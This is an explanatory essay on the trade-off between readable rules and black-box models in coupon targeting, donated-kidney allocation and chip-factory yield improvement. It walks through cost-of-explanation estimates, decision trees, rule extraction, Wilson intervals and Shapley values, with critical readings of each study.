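The rule that agrees with the black box on the most households loses money, and the most profitable rule agrees with it on the fewest. Agreement is counted per household, so a household worth 20 cents counts as much as one worth $3.

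Zhang's own version of copying avoids this particular mistake by weighting each disagreement by the money at stake. It minimises

L(d, d′) = Σ 1{d(xᵢ) ≠ d′(xᵢ)} × |wᵢ|,

where d is the black box, d′ is the simple rule, and wᵢ is the estimated gain from mailing household i. In the example, the most profitable rule disagrees with the perfect black box over $160 (the $60 and $100 groups), less than any other rule, so copying now gives the right answer. But suppose the black box has fitted some noise and also mails the "Christmas and spring" group. The closest copy is then "bought at Christmas", which differs from the black box over only $100. It gains $100 when the shop could have had $240.

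Copying the black box this way is therefore as good as direct fitting if the black box does at least as well as the simple rules for every customer. Zhang expects this to hold with enough data, because a flexible model then comes close to the best possible policy. With less data, the copy can repeat the black box's mistakes. Direct fitting also needs enough data, since it guarantees the highest estimated profit only on the training households. The exhaustive search over two-condition sentences had the highest estimated profit on those households but did worse on new ones.

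In Zhang's trial, the directly fitted sentence earned $2.80 per household and the copy earned $2.59. (He gives the copy's cost of explanation as 53 cents, but the profits he reports imply 44.) The comparison is biased toward direct fitting, because the direct method used all of the training data, while he trained the copy's black box on one half and made the copy with the other. The gap is also smaller than the standard errors, so the theoretical argument is stronger than this evidence.

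Zhang's other evidence is that a directly fitted sentence with two conditions earned 4 or 5 cents more than the policy tree, which he describes as a simplified causal forest. However, *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) explains that policy-tree algorithms search for the tree with the highest estimated value. They are not trained to imitate a black box's decisions, so Zhang's comparison is weak evidence about copying.

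### A black box as a teacher

A black-box model can help build a simple rule that doesn't imitate it. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020) first train boosted trees to predict whether a customer would buy at each possible price. They then grow a single small tree that sets one price per leaf, choosing each split to maximise the revenue that the boosted trees predict. The boosted trees estimate outcomes missing from the data, such as whether a shopper who saw a price of $2.99 would have bought at $1.99.

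On six simulated datasets, this method earned more on average than trees fitted directly to observed revenue. On one of them, it averaged $3.36 and the directly fitted trees $3.13, where the best possible average was $3.49. The advantage was greatest with small samples, where a leaf may contain only a few customers who saw a given price. Biggs and colleagues also found that their method beat a simpler form of copying. Their results support Zhang's advice to aim for money instead of resemblance to the black box, but they count against discarding the black box. It probably helps more with ordinary sales records than in a trial like Zhang's, because prices in those records often depend on who the customer is.

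In the same simulations, readable trees averaging 5.4 leaves earned $3.37, about 0.6% less than the $3.39 the boosted trees earned. Trees with more leaves sometimes earned slightly more than the boosted trees. In grocery data, the method raised predicted revenue by 67% for strawberries and 22% for milk over the shop's existing prices. Those two figures are estimates from another boosted-tree model, and nobody charged the new prices.

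Biggs and colleagues also worked with an airline that has to file its fare rules before distributing them, so it had little use for an unreadable pricing policy, however well the policy predicted. A readable tree of depth 3 or 4 for each route still raised predicted revenue over current prices.

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) offers a general way to make such comparisons, by finding the best-performing model at each level of interpretability and plotting the results as a curve. A manager can then see how much profit one more condition would add. Making a policy simpler does not always make it readable. In *Coarse Personalization*, Zhang and Misra find that a company could offer only five promotions and keep more than 99.5% of the extra profit from full personalisation, but an algorithm still assigns them to customers.

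### Fines, customers and other retailers

Zhang compares the cost of explanation with the fine a company could face for keeping its black box. At 23 cents per customer, explanation would cost a company with 10 million customers $2.3 million for one month's campaign. He assumes a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty under European data protection law, which makes the expected fine $2 million. On these figures, the company would earn more by breaking the law, and regulators would have to raise the chance of a fine above 11.5% to make compliance more profitable. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang said that firms should comply and that the calculation can help regulators design their enforcement.

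The comparison is only an illustration. Zhang chose the 10% himself, and a company that mailed coupons every month would lose $27.6 million a year by his estimate. The true cost of explanation could also be close to zero, given the standard errors. The law also may not require a one-sentence rule, or any explanation at all, for a $10 coupon.

The 23-cent figure comes from a single coupon campaign in 2003, and Zhang removed customers who spent more than $800 that December. He thinks the sentence did well partly because the coupon's effect did not vary in very complicated ways between households, and he expects black boxes to do better with larger datasets or more varied customers. However, a sentence is about the most restrictive kind of readable model. Zhang did not test an additive model, which might have recovered some of the lost profit and which the retailer's staff could still have inspected.

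He also had no data on what customers gain from an explanation, but he suggests that people who understand a rule can learn how to qualify and may think better of the company. The retailer would not want customers to learn from this rule that spending $200 at the store in spring can make them ineligible for a coupon at Christmas. Competitors could read the rule too. Carnegie Mellon University describes a theoretical study of competing firms in which requiring full explanations could leave consumers worse off, because firms allowed to explain less had more reason to improve their products.

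Zhang told the Mack Institute that a simple rule can still be unfair, since it can discriminate more than a complex model that distinguishes between individuals more finely. He also expects the effect of black-box targeting on customers to depend on competition. A firm with rivals may use it to offer better deals, while a monopolist may use it to find out how much each customer will pay.

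## Placing donated kidneys

The people who place donated kidneys have to balance two kinds of mistake, neither of which has a market price. A retailer deciding whether to mail a coupon, by contrast, can use its postage and profit margin. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tested whether readable rules could settle most kidney placement decisions and leave the uncertain ones to a person.

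### Leaving the waiting list

When someone in the United States donates kidneys after death, a computer ranks the compatible patients on the national waiting list. An organ procurement organisation then offers the kidneys to the patients' transplant centres in that order. A kidney deteriorates while centres consider and refuse it, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 went unused. If the organisation's staff expect a kidney to become unusable before a centre accepts it, they may offer it out of sequence, directly to a centre they think will take it. This could save the kidney, but patients higher on the list lose their chance of getting it.

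Staff have no common standard for when to stop following the list. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024 were out of sequence. It covers 4,313 donors who gave one kidney through the list and the other outside it. For the second kidney, staff typically stopped following the list at about position 393 in 2020 and at position 28 by 2024. Each donor's two kidneys had the same quality score, although one can have damage that the other lacks. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, those given the out-of-sequence kidney had typically spent 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years for those given the other. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) calls the threshold for leaving the list opaque and subjective,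 and suggests that machine learning could set it.

Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. Their models predict early acceptance, meaning that a patient in the first 100 positions on the list will get the kidney. The researchers chose 100 because the risk of discard was 20% at the start of the list but 58% for kidneys still unplaced at position 100. The test set has 21,574 kidneys, of which 65.5% were accepted early.

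### Growing a decision tree

The simplest of the readable models is a single decision tree. CART, the standard algorithm, starts with all the training kidneys in one group. It tries every input and threshold, splits the group at the best one, and repeats the process within each new group. It usually scores a split by Gini impurity, which for a group of n kidneys with a share p accepted early is

n × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²).

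The impurity is zero when every kidney in the group had the same outcome. In an invented example, 70 of 100 kidneys were accepted early. Predicting early acceptance for all of them is wrong 30 times, and the impurity is 42. Splitting them by creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when kidneys work poorly, gives two groups of 50, with 45 early acceptances in one and 25 in the other. The best predictions are still wrong 5 + 25 = 30 times, but the combined impurity falls to 34. An algorithm that counted only errors would therefore measure no benefit from this split, even though 45 of the 50 kidneys in the first group had the same outcome.

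CART is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier split. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether two yes-or-no facts agree. Neither fact is informative alone, so CART has no reason to split on either first, although a tree that tested both would predict the outcome perfectly.

Optimal-tree methods search for the best tree of a given size. The fastest ones rely on the fact that, once the first test is fixed, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the other:

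E(D, d) = min over tests t of [E(D₁, d − 1) + E(D₂, d − 1)].

Here E(D, d) is the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on the cases D, and D₁ and D₂ are the groups that test t creates. At depth zero, E is the number of cases with the less common outcome. The algorithm often reaches the same group by applying the same tests in a different order, so it stores each result and reuses it. It finds a tree of depth 4 in seconds with 100,000 cases and 100 yes-or-no inputs, but takes more than two hours with a million cases and 200 inputs.

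van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 datasets. At the same maximum depth, optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART caught up when it could grow without a limit, but its trees were then five times as large as the optimal ones. The main benefit of an optimal tree is therefore that a person has less to read.

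Pollack and colleagues used CART for the kidney study and did not try an optimal tree method. Their tree has more than 80 leaves. An optimal tree might have been much smaller with similar accuracy. An optimal method could also have minimised the penalty for wrong decisions directly, without a substitute such as Gini impurity.

### Extracting rules from a forest

Each leaf in a random forest gives a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to that leaf. A forest has thousands of leaves, and many of the rules are nearly identical.

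Liu and Mazumder (2023), in *FIRE*, describe a way to pick out a small set. Their algorithm gives each rule j a weight wⱼ and minimises

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ(xᵢ))² + penalty(w),

where rⱼ(x) is the leaf's prediction if case x meets its conditions and zero otherwise. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes those rules. An older method, RuleFit, uses a penalty that keeps growing with the size of a weight, so it also shrinks the weights of good rules and chooses poorly among near-duplicates. FIRE's penalty levels off for large weights. On 25 datasets, with fewer than 15 rules allowed, FIRE's test error was typically 46% lower than RuleFit's.

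Pollack and colleagues allowed up to 128 rules, and FIRE selected 80 from nine trees. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that users of FIRE cannot directly control how many rules they get. In the kidney study, limits of 16 and 32 produced the same 14 rules. Pollack's team then discarded FIRE's weights, kept only the 80 rules' conditions, and measured each rule's rate of early acceptance on 21,573 validation kidneys not used in training. The full forest's accuracy therefore does not carry over to the 80 rules.

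### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a kidney will find a patient early. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list risks wasting it, and the researchers set the cost of this mistake at 1. Sending a kidney out of sequence when it would have found a patient early unfairly bypasses people, and this costs β. The expected costs are

keep on the list: 1 − p

send out of sequence: βp.

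Keeping the kidney on the list is at least as good as removing it when 1 − p ≤ βp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + β). The researchers chose β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2/3. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would leave the list, because the expected loss is 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it goes. Someone who considered bypassing patients twice as bad as risking a kidney would set β at 2, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. No dataset can determine β, but stating its value at least lets people debate the choice.

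The table shows test results with the threshold at 2/3. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), the usual clinical score, runs from 0 to 100, with lower values for better kidneys. The calibrated version converts this score into a probability of early acceptance.

| Model | Accuracy | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.815 | 0.131 |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.140 |
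| Single tree (CART) | 0.788 | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression, five inputs | 0.758 | 0.165 |
| KDPI, calibrated | 0.739 | 0.180 |
| KDPI, fixed cut-off at 85 | 0.744 | 0.245 |

XGBoost is 7.6 percentage points more accurate than the calibrated clinical score, and the single tree closes nearly two-thirds of that gap. The remaining 2.7 points amount to about 580 kidneys in the test set. The fixed cut-off is slightly more accurate than the calibrated score, but its errors do far more harm overall because it leaves many more hard-to-place kidneys on the list.

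### When a rule may act

A rule's measured rate could be above 2/3 by chance. Pollack and colleagues therefore calculate a 99% interval for each rule and let it act only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. They use the Wilson interval,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of validation kidneys that match the rule, p̂ is the share of them accepted early, and z is about 2.58. If 300 of 400 matching kidneys found a patient early, the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.80. All of it is above 0.667, so the rule keeps the kidney on the list. If 75 of 100 did, the rate is still 75%, but the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.84 and the rule abstains.

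Every kidney falls into exactly one leaf of the single tree, but it may match several forest rules or none. For the forest rules, the researchers take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among those that match, so the set acts only if every matching rule would take the same action. If none matches, the set abstains. The final decision combines the two models:

1. If the tree and the forest rules choose the same action, take it.
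2. If one acts and the other abstains, follow the one that acts.
3. If both abstain, or they choose opposite actions, defer the kidney to a person.

One group of kidneys has a KDPI above 90.5, scarring in more than 20% of the filters, and damaged blood vessels. Its estimated rate of early acceptance is 3% to 7% in the tree and 2% to 6% in the forest rules, so these kidneys leave the list. Another group has a KDPI of 41.5 or less and fairly low creatinine, but some scarring between the filters. Its estimated rate is 49% to 71% in the tree, and no forest rule covers it, so a person has to decide.

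The interval describes the average for a group, so acting on a rule can be justified even if the rule is often wrong about individual kidneys. Even under the rule with 300 early acceptances in 400, one kidney in four was not accepted early, and more data would not change that.

### What the rules resolved

Rules resolved 20,181 of the 21,574 test kidneys, or 93.5%. The researchers had no human decisions for the other 1,393, so they used XGBoost's instead.

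| Group of kidneys | Number | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 17,121 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Only the tree acts | 1,689 | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Only the forest rules act | 1,371 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Deferred | 1,393 | – | 0.704 |
| All, with XGBoost deciding deferred cases | 21,574 | 0.802 | 0.815 |

Using rules wherever they could act lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, or about 290 more errors. Roughly 220 of these were on kidneys for which only one model acted. Average cost rose by 9.1%, from 0.131 to 0.143.

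XGBoost was less accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those where the two readable models agreed, as it should be if deferral picks out difficult cases. But it was even less accurate on the kidneys that one readable model had decided alone. The procedure therefore leaves some of the hardest cases to the rules and passes somewhat easier ones to a person. Pollack and colleagues suggest that outcomes for kidneys decided by a single model may be more random, while the deferred cases may contain patterns that a more complex model can find.

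A stricter policy would act only when both readable models agree. This would resolve 79.4% of kidneys, and the average cost would be 0.135, only 3.1% above XGBoost's. Staff would have to decide on the remaining 20.6%, often quickly. Nobody knows how well they would do on these cases, or how often they would override the rules on the others, because XGBoost took their place throughout.

### Checking the rules against medical research

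The models learn what transplant centres did, and centres may have been wrong to refuse some kidneys. Because the rules are readable, someone can compare them with medical evidence. Pollack and colleagues tried this with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. It reviewed 113 rules, made up of 78 forest rules and 35 from the tree, after the researchers had merged neighbouring leaves that led to the same action. The agent chose 18 research papers and two official documents, and sorted the rules into three groups:

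- It kept 62 rules as they were.
- It referred 43 to physicians because the evidence was mixed or insufficient.
- It suggested reversing eight, all of which sent kidneys out of sequence.

Six of those eight rules concern high creatinine. One covers kidneys with a KDPI of 43.5 or less and creatinine above 3.765 mg/dL, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Between 16% and 53% of these kidneys were placed with a patient early. The agent cited studies in which kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function that often shows up as high creatinine, did not necessarily fail sooner after transplant. The other two rules treat scarring in more than 10% of the kidney's filters as a reason to leave the list, which the agent considered too low a threshold.

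If the agent's recommendations were sound, 86.6% of the kidneys that the rules had resolved could still get an automatic decision, but nobody has established that they are, and no clinician has validated the results. The researchers told the agent to prioritize creatinine rules when looking for rules to reconsider, so it is not surprising that most of its proposed reversals concern creatinine. They also encouraged it to be permissive in keeping and reversing rules, and set no search terms or standards for weighing evidence. The agent wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and several referrals, and used a script it had written to assign the remaining reasons by type.

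Another problem with the proposed reversals is that they rely on studies of whether a kidney will work after transplant, while the rules predict whether a centre will accept it in time. If centres still refuse kidneys with high creatinine, keeping one on the list may waste it, even if it would have worked well. For a kidney with a 30% chance of early acceptance, the study's own figures give an expected loss of 0.70 for staying on the list and 0.15 for leaving it. The research is a reason to persuade surgeons to accept these kidneys sooner, and the rule should change once they do.

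An auditor reading the rules could catch other oddities. One rule depends on whether the recorded state is California. Another applies only to kidneys recovered by 2019, so it can never match a new kidney.

A readable rule is also hard to audit if its inputs are unreliable. The *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) from OPTN, the network that sets American allocation policy, discusses a proposal to classify a kidney as hard to place if it had spent more than six hours in cold storage without blood flow when a centre accepted it. The network's data committee objected that the system could not establish how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence. Without that information, nobody could have checked whether staff had followed the rule, even though it is simple.

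### Would the rules save kidneys?

The test data included 2,738 discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85. The rules, with XGBoost handling deferred cases, would have sent 1,920 of them (70.1%) out of sequence, compared with 2,079 for XGBoost alone. The researchers estimate that the rules could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023.

This does not show that those kidneys would have found a patient. The study is retrospective and excluded all donors with a record of out-of-sequence offers, so its data cover only kidneys offered in list order. The 1980s pneumonia records had a similar gap. The cost formula also assigns no cost to a hard-to-place kidney once it leaves the list, as though a centre would always take it. Some hard-to-place kidneys do find a patient through the list. Of the 7,447 test kidneys with no early acceptance, about one in five was later placed with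 a patient further down.

The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant network, doubts that allocating organs out of sequence helps. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* points out that the share of organs going unused has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation, and that procurement organisations which do more of it tend to waste more organs. This is weak evidence of harm, because organisations that handle more hard-to-place organs would probably do more of both, but it is a reason not to assume that every flagged kidney is saved. HRSA also states that no exceptions for expedited placement are currently approved, and OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* explains that the legal provision for avoiding waste gives discretion to transplant centres, not procurement organisations. Putting the rules into practice would therefore require a policy change.

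The published error rates imply that, at β = 0.5, the procedure would send about 8,000 of the 21,574 test kidneys (37%) out of sequence, which could bypass many patients. About 2,400 of those kidneys had gone to a patient early through the list. A policymaker who shared HRSA's concern for fairness would choose a much higher β, which would send fewer kidneys out of sequence but also lower the maximum number that could be saved.

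The rules may also be out of date. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% of kidneys in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025, but the researchers mixed the years at random when they divided the data. A rule with a pooled rate of 75% could now have a true rate below the threshold. Its interval would not show this, because it accounts only for the number of kidneys, not for changes over time. Fitting the rules to the earlier years and applying them to the latest would be a fairer test.

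Finally, the model may not be readable as a whole. Liu and Mazumder kept to fewer than 15 rules, with at most three conditions each, so that people could read the set. The kidney model has 80 overlapping rules and a tree with more than 80 leaves. A coordinator can see why one kidney left the list, since only a few rules apply to it, but would struggle to predict how changing one rule would affect the rest. A much smaller version, with the same tree but only seven forest rules, performed about as well. It still resolved 89.2% of kidneys, and its average cost was slightly lower, at 0.141, probably because XGBoost decided more of the cases.

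## Improving yield in chip manufacturing

Unlike the kidney researchers, who tried to settle most cases with rules that people could read, a Swiss chip factory kept its black-box model and used explanations of it to choose which machines to run. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes the project and the experiment that tested the resulting recommendations on the production line.

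### The factory and its data

The factory, in Lenzburg, belonged to Hitachi ABB Power Grids and made transistor chips for uses such as power transmission and trains. Production starts with wafers, thin slices of silicon. A batch of 25 wafers goes through 200 processes together, including implantation, which adds impurities to change how the silicon conducts, and etching, which removes material from the surface. The factory then cuts each wafer into 62 chips, tests them all, and calculates its yield, the share of chips that pass.

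The company supplied records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips. Each batch had 3,614 measurements, such as the gas flow in a machine or the number of scratches on the wafers. To keep the true yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average score was 82.1 and the median was about 85.5. Around a tenth of the batches scored below 65, which the company considered poor.

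Yield is measured only at the end, so a low yield does not show which of the 200 processes caused it. Correlations were little help, because only one of the 3,614 measurements had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

### Predicting yield

The researchers fitted nine kinds of model to 957 batches and tested them on the other 240. The last column, calculated from the published errors, shows how much each model reduced squared error compared with always predicting the average.

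| Model | Average error (points of yield) | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 9.10 | – |
| Linear regression | 9.08 | 0% |
| Lasso (a linear model that drops weak inputs) | 7.53 | 28% |
| Deep neural network | 6.74 | 38% |
| Optimal decision tree | 6.72 | 40% |
| Random forest | 6.25 | 47% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6.24 | 46% |

The boosted trees had a statistically significant 17% lower average error than the lasso. They beat the single decision tree, which had at most five levels, by about half a point, which was not significant. Accuracy alone was therefore a weak reason to prefer the black-box boosted trees to a readable tree. The researchers did not try an additive model. Even the best models left more than half of the squared error unexplained.

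### Shapley values

To find out which measurements drove the predictions, Senoner and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when it has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input j is

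φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where N is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is what j adds to the inputs in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before j.

Suppose a model predicts 10 with neither of two inputs known, 14 with A, 12 with B and 20 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
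|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Input A adds 4 on its own, and input B adds 2. Together they add the full difference of 10. The method splits the extra 4 equally, so A receives 6 and B receives 4.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows why using a single order can mislead. Its example model predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If half of patients have each symptom, independently, the average prediction is 20. An older method assigns credit in the order in which the tree tests its inputs. When the tree tests fever first, the method gives fever 20 and cough 40 for a patient with both symptoms. Now suppose the model adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, and the tree now tests cough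 first. The older method gives cough 25 and fever 40, so cough's credit falls even though cough has become more important to the model. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

Lundberg and colleagues cite a proof that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that always sum to the prediction, assign zero to missing inputs, and never fall when an input's effect on the model grows. The proof assumes a definition of what the model predicts when some inputs are missing, and that definition is open to dispute.

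### Fast calculation for trees

Two inputs require four values of v, one for each set of inputs, and every additional input doubles the number. For 3,614 inputs, the number of sets has 1,088 digits. The TreeSHAP algorithm, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid evaluating every set separately.

1. To find a tree's expected prediction with some inputs missing, send the case down the tree. At a test on a known input, follow the matching branch. At a test on a missing input, follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that took it.
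2. Instead of repeating this for every set of inputs, make one pass through the tree and keep track of what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. The sizes matter because the weights in the formula depend on them.
3. Add up the results for all the trees, since the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values.

The method works because only the inputs tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a case gets there. A tree of depth 3 tests at most three inputs on each path, however many columns the table has. With T trees, L leaves per tree, M inputs and depth D, the computation falls from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to the order of T × L × D². For 1,200 trees of depth 3, the largest boosted model that Senoner and colleagues considered, T × L × D² is 1,200 × 8 × 9 = 86,400. Explaining all the training batches took about one second on an office computer.

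Software has to estimate Shapley values for tabular foundation models by running the network on many partial inputs, because these models are not made of trees. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 does this up to 120 times faster when it stores and reuses its calculations for the training rows. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a network trained to output approximate Shapley values directly. On one dataset, this network explained 50 predictions in 0.08 seconds, while a general-purpose method took over an hour.

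### Compared with which batches?

A Shapley value explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction over some background data, so changing the background can change the Shapley value. In the two-input example, suppose every background case has the same value of B as the case being explained, and A varies as before. The prediction with neither input known is now 12, because it already reflects B's value. Learning A raises it to 20, and learning B changes nothing. A therefore receives 8 and B receives 0, although the model and the case are the same.

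Both answers are valid. The first explains why this case differs from cases in general, and the second explains why it differs from others with the same B. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore recommends choosing the background to suit the question. For example, an engineer might compare a bad batch with all batches, or only with good ones from the same month.

When inputs are correlated, the attribution also depends on how a missing input is defined. Suppose a model predicts 10 × A and ignores B, but B always equals A, and each is 1 in half of the batches and 0 in the rest. For a batch where both are 1, the prediction is 5 points above average, and those points must be divided between A and B. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two common definitions. The interventional definition fills in the missing input from background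 cases regardless of the known inputs, so A gets all 5 points. The conditional definition uses only background cases that match the known inputs. Since B reveals A, each gets 2.5 points.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right way to assign credit among correlated measurements depends on the application. Suppose a model uses measurement A but not measurement B, which is correlated with A. A developer checking what the model uses would want B to receive no credit. An engineer looking for a physical fault may want B to receive some, because the fault could lie in whatever B measures. Senoner and colleagues define their attribution values conditionally, so a measurement can receive credit through its correlation with others.

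Neither definition measures the effect of changing something in the factory. If a model relies on a pressure gauge, the gauge will receive a large attribution, but adjusting its needle won't improve the chips. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The pneumonia model posed the same problem, since asthma lowered its predictions but was not a reason to send patients home. Other attribution methods may rank the same inputs differently, and theorems limit what any of them can guarantee.

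### From attributions to machines

Senoner and colleagues needed a ranking of processes, but they had one Shapley value for every measurement in every batch. They first averaged the sizes of each measurement's values, ignoring signs, and then added up the averages within each process:

Φⱼ = (1/M) Σᵢ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾| and Θₖ = Σ Φⱼ over the measurements j in process k.

Here M is the number of batches and i indexes them. About 99% of the measurements had an average below 0.1 points of yield. Implantation process 25 came first with a total of 4.18, and etching process 166 came second with 2.30. The company had agreed to test two changes, so the researchers chose these two processes.

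Ignoring the signs prevents opposite effects within a process from cancelling out, but it can exaggerate a process's importance. If one measurement added 3 points to every batch and another subtracted 3, the process would score 6 without affecting any prediction. A process with many measurements can also score high even if each value is small. Process 166 had 173 measurements, and only one of them was among the top ten.

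The ranking did not identify anything the factory could change, because the important measurements in both processes were readings that nobody could set directly. Engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine had done the work, which the factory could choose. The researchers therefore added up the signed Shapley values for the process in each batch, then averaged these totals for each machine.

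| Process | Machine | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation (25) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| Implantation (25) | QI614 | −11.42 |
| Implantation (25) | QI615 | +2.40 |
| Etching (166) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| Etching (166) | QP212 | +1.57 |
| Etching (166) | QP232 | −12.54 |
| Etching (166) | QP233 | −13.48 |

The recommendation was to use machines QI615 and QP212. Among the 240 test batches, those that went through both machines had yields 22.7 points higher on average than the rest. This was only a correlation, and the two groups could have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment.

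### One batch, four routes

For the experiment, the company randomly picked one new batch of 24 wafers. It divided them into four groups of six wafers, or 372 chips per group, and treated the groups identically except in the two processes.

| Group | Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 |
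| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine raised yield by 35 to 48 points. Changing the implantation machine raised it by 12.4 points with the bad etching machine but by only 0.3 with the good one. With a single batch and no reported margin of error, the 0.3-point gain is no evidence of an effect, but the gain from etching would be hard to attribute to chance.

The attributions showed which machine was better in each process, but not how large the effects were. They implied a gap of about 16 points between the two implantation machines and 15 between the two etching machines. Senoner and colleagues explain that process 25 ranked higher because the factory had used that process's bad machines more often. That could explain the ranking of the processes, but not why the gaps between machines were similar, since each machine's average includes only the batches it processed.

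After seeing the results, the company's experts suggested physical causes. The two poor implantation machines tended to shed particles that ruin chips. One type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched wafers in four places. These explanations make a causal effect more believable and point to another remedy, repairing the loading mechanism.

### A fifth, a half or three-quarters

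The published 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that fail, compares Group 4 with the average of the historical batches, not with the control group. The rescaled yields give almost the same figure, (86.0 − 82.1)/(100 − 82.1) = 21.8%, which suggests that the best historical batch had hardly any failures. Group 4's yield loss was about 77% lower than that of Group 1, which used the worst machine in each process.

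ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, a press account, reports that defective products fell by over 50% "in one experiment". It also reports an error rate four times higher in the control group, which fits the published yields, where the control group lost 61.8 points against 14.0. The reduction of just over 50% most likely comes from a later rollout on another product.

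| Comparison | Reduction in yield loss |
|---|---|
| Group 4 and the historical average | 21.7% |
| Group 4 and Group 1 | about 77% |
| Second product, before and after the changes | 51.3% |

The 77% figure is the best evidence that the machines matter, because the wafers came from the same batch and otherwise had the same treatment. But it overstates what the factory could gain, since few batches would normally go through both of the worst machines. The 21.7% figure is closer to the practical benefit, but it rests on six wafers. Their yield of 86.0 was about the same as the median historical batch's, which makes sense if most batches already used good machines. For example, if one batch in six had taken a worse route and lost 22.7 points, rerouting those batches would raise the average by 3.8 points, close to the 3.9-point gap between Group 4 and the historical average.

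For the rollout, the company chose a chip with a low yield that nobody could explain. Engineers changed each of the two etching processes that the model identified. Yield loss from July to August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. The rollout covered far more chips than the experiment but had no control group. The company had picked the chip for its low yield, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Other conditions in the factory may also have changed over the summer.

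### What did the explanations contribute?

The recommendation combined three kinds of evidence. Shapley values identified the measurements that the model relied on, engineers determined that the choice of machine could affect those measurements, and an experiment showed that changing machines raised the yield. The experiment's success does not prove that the Shapley values were causal estimates, and they could have described the model accurately even if the experiment had failed.

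The experiment also did not test the value of explanations. All four groups tested machines identified using Shapley values, and no group used changes that engineers had chosen from the same data and model without explanations. Experiments comparing factory inspectors' work with and without heat maps address that question more directly.

The researchers compared their method with alternatives on the historical data. The lasso kept only one measurement, from process 25, so engineers relying on it would have looked at implantation and missed the etching fault. In the experimental batch, fixing implantation alone raised the yield from 38.2 to 50.6, while fixing etching alone raised it to 85.7. For the second product, a lasso with squared terms and interactions found nothing. The company confirmed that its usual tools had missed both etching processes for that product.

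The readable decision tree also failed, because its splits suggested that QP233 did no harm. However, the researchers read the tree by eye but used Shapley values for the boosted trees. When they applied Shapley values to a random forest, they got the same two processes and the same two machines. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the tree failed because it was a poorer model or because reading it by eye was a poorer method.

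Listing the average yield for every machine in each of the 200 processes and investigating the worst might also have worked. Given the 22.7-point difference in the test batches, the bad etching machines might well have stood out. Such a list would produce some false alarms, but so can Shapley values. Senoner and colleagues do not report trying this simpler method.

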